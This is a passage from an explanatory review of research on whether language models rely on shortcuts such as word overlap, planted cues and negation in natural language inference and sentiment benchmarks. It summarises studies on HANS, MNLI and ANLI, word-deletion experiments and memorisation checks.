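The developers normally excluded examples of the construction they were testing. Accuracy also rose considerably when they allowed such examples, much as fine-tuning on HANS-like pairs had raised BERT's accuracy.

Examples seem to help most with base models, which have had pretraining but no instruction tuning. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six such models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on SNLI, MNLI and HANS, and on ANLI, an NLI dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. All six did poorly without examples, improved sharply with one and gained little after three or four. A base model only continues text, so it may need an example to show what kind of answer to give.

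The wording of the question can affect a model's score more than the examples do. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, tested LLaMA models and their instruction-tuned versions on ANLI in 1,536 combinations of settings, such as model size, number of examples and wording. The larger models scored from below chance to 67%, and the choice between good and bad wordings affected scores more than any other setting.

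### Cues in the examples

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, adapted the planted-cue experiment to prompts. They gave each model four solved examples and added a cue to the end of the examples that had one of the two labels. The cue was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same cue to test sentences with the opposite label. The table shows the results on SST-2.

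| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Points lost with the word | Points lost with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 50.2% | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 63.3% | 51.1 | 48.1 |
| OPT 1.3B | 90.1% | 5.8 | 21.8 |
| OPT 2.7B | 86.1% | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| OPT 6.7B | 93.5% | 8.5 | 23.6 |
| OPT 13B | 96.0% | 20.6 | 33.7 |

Adding the cue only to the examples changed accuracy by at most 6.4 points across three sentiment datasets, and adding it only to the test sentences changed accuracy by less than 4 points. The large losses therefore came from having the cue in both places, not from the cue damaging the text.

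Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. The SST-2 results mostly fit this, but their results on product reviews do not. On those reviews, the sentence lowered the largest OPT model's score by 34.6 points and the three smaller models' scores by between 49 and 59.

It is also debatable whether following the cue is a mistake, because both rules fit every example in the prompt, as in an MSGS task without inoculation. The only hints about which rule the user means are the labels "positive" and "negative", and perhaps a word like "Sentiment".

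In prompts with eight examples, a cue that appeared in only one example hurt performance more than a cue that appeared in all four examples with the same label. This is hard to explain as ordinary learning from evidence. Tang and colleagues take it as a sign that models are very good at spotting shortcuts. The model may instead copy the label of whichever example most resembles the test sentence, and a single example with the cue would stand out more.

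Weber and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about natural cues. They compared prompts with examples from MNLI to prompts with examples from HANS or ANLI. The source of the examples made very little difference to prompted models' accuracy on HANS and ANLI, whereas the source of the training data made a large difference for fine-tuned RoBERTa models.

The two findings are compatible because the cues differ greatly in strength. Only about 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs (2,419 of 392,702) have a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. Five random examples would include such a pair about 3% of the time, so the prompt could hardly teach the word-matching heuristic. But a prompted model might already have the heuristic from earlier training, and changing the examples would not reveal that.

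### Chat models on HANS

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight chat models on Shortcut Suite, which includes 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic. They asked for the answer directly, included three random MNLI examples in the prompt, or instructed the model to reason step by step. The table shows four of the models, with the three figures for non-entailed pairs in the order lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published scores.

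| Model | Prompt | Non-entailed | Entailed, average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Direct | 100, 73.5, 80.0 | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | Three examples | 99.3, 71.3, 92.0 | 94% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | Step by step | 100, 61.3, 94.0 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Direct | 83.8, 58.3, 40.2 | 65% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Three examples | 38.7, 23.3, 9.3 | 94% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Step by step | 77.3, 59.3, 35.3 | 73% | 65% |
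| LLaMA2 70B | Direct | 40.7, 53.8, 34.9 | 69% | 56% |
| LLaMA2 70B | Three examples | 3.6, 3.1, 1.6 | 100% | 51% |
| LLaMA2 70B | Step by step | 69.7, 44.7, 25.3 | 72% | 59% |
| LLaMA2 13B | Direct | 42.2, 6.0, 0.8 | 98% | 57% |
| LLaMA2 13B | Three examples | 48.5, 12.4, 12.1 | 92% | 58% |
| LLaMA2 13B | Step by step | 74.6, 56.8, 41.7 | 55% | 57% |

GPT-4 did far better than the BERT models of 2019, even though the experimenters did not fine-tune it on MNLI. It rejected hypotheses that swapped the subject and object, but still accepted about a quarter of the subsequences that did not follow from the premise.

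Adding three examples to the prompt mainly made LLaMA2 70B answer "entailment" almost every time. Its scores on non-entailed pairs fell from 40.7%, 53.8% and 34.9% to under 4%, but its overall accuracy fell only from 56% to 51%, because it could barely distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs without the examples. The examples are unlikely to have taught it a heuristic, since three random MNLI pairs rarely include one with complete overlap, and its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 58%.

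Yuan and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 examples from HANS instead of MNLI. Accuracy averaged over both labels and all three heuristics was 72%, compared with 63% without examples. They describe the result as still worse than using no examples, but this is true only of the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs.

### Reasoning step by step

Yuan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. One of their main examples is LLaMA2 13B, whose accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs rose from 0.8% to 41.7% when the prompt was changed. However, its accuracy on entailed constituent pairs fell from 95.9% to 53.9%, so the model had stopped favouring "entailment" but was no better at distinguishing entailed pairs from non-entailed ones.

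Mistral 7B did benefit, with its overall HANS accuracy rising from 68% to 75%. GPT-4 improved on constituents but got worse on subsequences, so its overall score barely changed.

Written reasoning can also repeat the heuristic as an argument. Given the premise "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor", one model wrote that this implies that the judge knew the lawyer, and answered "entailment". In another case, a model misread "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers" as meaning that the doctors believed something about the managers, and reasoned from that. The second case looks more like a parsing error than a shortcut, though both produce the same wrong label.

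These were chat models instructed to reason. Newer "reasoning models" get extra training to work through a problem before they answer, so the 2024 results may not apply to them.

### Negation added to SST-2

Shortcut Suite also includes SST-2 sentences with an irrelevant negation at the end, such as "and green is not red". These endings lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 8.0 points. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.2%. The models answered "negative" more often, which suggests that they treated negation as a sign of a bad review.

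The same endings lowered scores much more on MNLI, where they came at the end of the hypothesis. GPT-4 fell from 85.6% to 54.3% and predicted contradiction more often. But this result is harder to interpret, because one of the endings, "and history never change", is not a logical truth. A careful reader could reasonably answer "neutral" when the premise doesn't mention history. The sentiment of a film review, by contrast, does not depend on whether such a statement is true.

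### Sentence patterns in the instructions

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a shortcut in the instruction rather than in the text to classify. Instructions on one topic often share a grammatical pattern, so a model could learn to connect the pattern with the topic and neglect the meaning. In their example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same pattern.

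Researchers deliberately linked sentence patterns to types of relation by fine-tuning OLMo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 statements about pairs of names, with a different pattern for each type. The models got 90% to 94% of the answers right when a statement kept its usual pattern, even when antonyms replaced some of its words. When the pattern came from another type of relation, accuracy fell to between 40% and 56%. The drop was no smaller for larger models.

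They then tested existing models on e-SNLI and Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled for sentiment. For each item, they separated the instructions that had led to a right answer from those that had led to a wrong one, and replaced words in both groups with synonyms. On the tweets, OLMo 2 7B scored 85% with the reworded instructions that had originally led to right answers and 48% with those that had led to wrong ones. On e-SNLI, it scored 61% and 46%. GPT-4o had similar gaps, scoring 69% and 36% on the tweets and 44% and 21% on e-SNLI.

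These gaps are weak evidence of a connection between pattern and topic, because the sorting could produce them. A model that failed with one wording will often fail again when synonyms replace a few words, whatever the reason for the failure. Stronger evidence would be high accuracy when random words fill a successful pattern. In that condition, OLMo 2 scored only 15% on the tweets. GPT-4o scored 89% on e-SNLI, twice its score with synonyms, which is hard to explain by any account.

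OLMo 2 is also the only one of these models known to have trained on the two datasets, so Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They tested no reasoning models. Their experiment with invented patterns shows that models can learn this kind of shortcut, but the later tests do not establish how often existing models use it.

### Answering when words are missing

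In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis published the most recent large study of prompted models on these tasks. They deleted whole classes of words or shuffled the word order, then measured how much of its performance each of eight language models kept. In the SNLI pair about a soccer game, for example, removing the nouns would leave "A with multiple playing" as the premise and "Some are playing a" as the hypothesis. People find many such items difficult or impossible to label.

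They measured the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

R = 100 × (s<sub>changed</sub> − c) / (s<sub>clean</sub> − c),

where s is the score on the changed or the original text and c is the accuracy of guessing. Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on MNLI and 68.5% without nouns. Guessing gives 33.3%, so R is 35.2/55.6, or 63%.

Deleting words also made some models favour one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items without nouns, compared with 52% of the originals. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this where they could by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest. DeepSeek kept 22% of its MNLI performance by ordinary accuracy and 49% with the correction.

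The table shows the results without nouns, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa for comparison. The ANLI figures are averages over its three parts.

| Model | MNLI, original | Kept without nouns | ANLI, original | Kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
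| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

Every system that answers directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. This contrast appeared in both fine-tuned and prompted models, and in both small and large OLMo models, which suggests that it comes mainly from the datasets. ANLI's annotators were trying to mislead a model, so they had a reason to avoid obvious cues.

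The models also kept most of their performance on SST-2. This is weaker evidence of shortcut learning than the MNLI result, because a review without nouns still contains adjectives such as "dull", so a person could often label it correctly too.

One difference between fine-tuning and prompting was that only fine-tuning benefited from examples without nouns. RoBERTa learned to make better use of the remaining words when its training data also lacked nouns, and its accuracy on MNLI without nouns rose from 72.8% to 77.7%. OLMo 3 32B's accuracy stayed at 72% whether the five examples in its prompt had their nouns or not.

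### Have the models memorised the tests?

MNLI is old and widely available, so the models might recognise its items even with words missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways:

- **Guessing a hidden word.** Qwen3.8-27B had to restore a word that appeared nowhere else in the item. It succeeded on 29% of the MNLI items and on 27% to 34% in the three parts of ANLI, so MNLI did not stand out.
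- **Probability of rare words.** A model should find even the unlikeliest words in a memorised text fairly probable. For OLMo 3 32B, this measure was highest on two parts of ANLI, not on MNLI.
- **Searching the training text.** OLMo's developers publish its pretraining data. Runs of 13 words from the premise turned up there for 72% and 71% of the items in those two parts of ANLI, but for only 21% of the MNLI items. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared.

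If memorisation explained the results, models should therefore cope better with ANLI, but they coped worse. The high figures for ANLI probably reflect the Wikipedia passages its annotators used as premises. Deletion also did no less harm to items whose premises appeared in OLMo's data. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and about 4 would be expected by chance.

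The search used the data for OLMo 2 because an index for OLMo 3 was not yet available, and it would miss paraphrased copies. The training data of the commercial models are unknown.

Madaan and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about accuracy on unchanged items. They pretrained two Llama-style models, so they could search the full training text for runs of eight tokens from each test. HANS had almost no overlap. Large parts of SNLI and MNLI did overlap, but leaving out those items barely changed the scores.

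### New items with and without cues

To rule out memorisation more directly, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 wrote hypotheses for 168 items by following MNLI's instructions and examples, and for another 148 they had to avoid the best-known cues. The other 52 items paired sentences from earlier and later versions of an article. Fourteen volunteers checked the labels. The table gives the range across models for the first two groups.

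| | MNLI style | Without known cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact items | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Kept without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

With the nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the other items. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models that took this test kept less on the MNLI-style items than on the others. This reversal would be expected if words such as "not" and "no" had been helping, because keeping only nouns and verbs removes them.

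The same reversal occurred on MNLI for Qwen and the two OLMo models. When the nouns were removed, they lost less on the easy items, which a hypothesis-only classifier could label, than on the rest. When only nouns and verbs were kept, they lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy items. The commercial models did not show this pattern on MNLI. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items when the nouns were removed.

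Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the reversal to function words, but keeping only nouns and verbs also removes adjectives and adverbs. When Qwen was given those as well, the share it kept on MNLI rose from 34% to 76%. Part-of-speech taggers usually label "not" and "never" as adverbs, so negation may still be the main cue, but ordinary adjectives and adverbs could account for part of the difference.

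The new items have other limits. Most had only one volunteer's label, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer. Some cues also remained, since a hypothesis-only classifier labelled 41.9% of the cue-free items correctly, compared with 65.5% of the MNLI-style items.

### The one reasoning model

Grok 4.7, which always reasons before it answers, was the only model without a clear contrast between MNLI and ANLI. With nouns removed, it kept 43% of its performance on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Reasoning might help a model infer more of the missing content or rely less on cues in the hypothesis.

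The difference may also come from the measurement. Grok's answer scores are not available, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could not correct for any preference for one answer. That correction more than doubled DeepSeek's figure on MNLI. Mistral Large 3, the other model without the correction, also had an unusually small contrast, 36% against 23%. Grok's results also come from only 400 items per task.

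On the new items, Grok showed the same pattern as the other models. It kept more of its performance on the MNLI-style items (50%) than on the cue-free ones (42%). Among the MNLI-style items, its drop was 22.7 points smaller on those that a hypothesis-only classifier could label than on the others.

### Do the models use shortcuts, or do the tests only allow them?

A model that labels a pair correctly without its nouns must be using something other than the full meaning, but it may do so only when the nouns are missing. The same problem arose with the RoBERTa model that relied on the hypothesis when the premise was uninformative. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore take their results as evidence about the benchmark more than about the models. Understanding both sentences is enough for a high score on MNLI, but it is not required.

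The scores on intact items support this reading. Each model was at most 5 points less accurate on the cue-free items than on the MNLI-style ones, so it could usually draw the inference without the known cues. But the items were easy, because the researchers kept only those on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label.

Newer benchmarks also allow shortcuts. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on word counts and similar features for 19 benchmarks and predicted the answers well above chance on several. They then compared the accuracy of language models on items the classifiers got right and on items they got wrong. Some models did better on the predictable items, but others did not, and Pacchiardi and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

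The remaining errors on MNLI are not much help either. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found some room for interpretation in all of them. In one item, the premise is that "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The official label is "contradiction", but the model answered "neutral", as did 31 of 100 people.

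The strongest evidence that models use shortcuts comes from tests where the text is intact and a cue points to the wrong answer, as in HANS and the planted-cue experiments. Many models from 2023 and 2024 failed such tests, though some of their errors came from a general preference for one label. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, a June 2026 review, also takes the sceptical view and places language models well below people at inference across different subjects. But it relies on results from BERT and Llama 2, whose best score in the cited comparison was an F1 of 51.8. Accuracy of 93% to 98% on new items without known cues makes that conclusion doubtful for current models, at least on encyclopedia and news text.

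It is unknown how often the newest models still accept a false subsequence. The cue-free items cannot measure this, because they contain no cue that points to the wrong answer. HANS has such cues, but a search of recent preprints found no HANS or SNLI scores for the flagship models of 2026. Even new NLI studies often test older models. For example, *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (September 2026) uses versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Phi-3.
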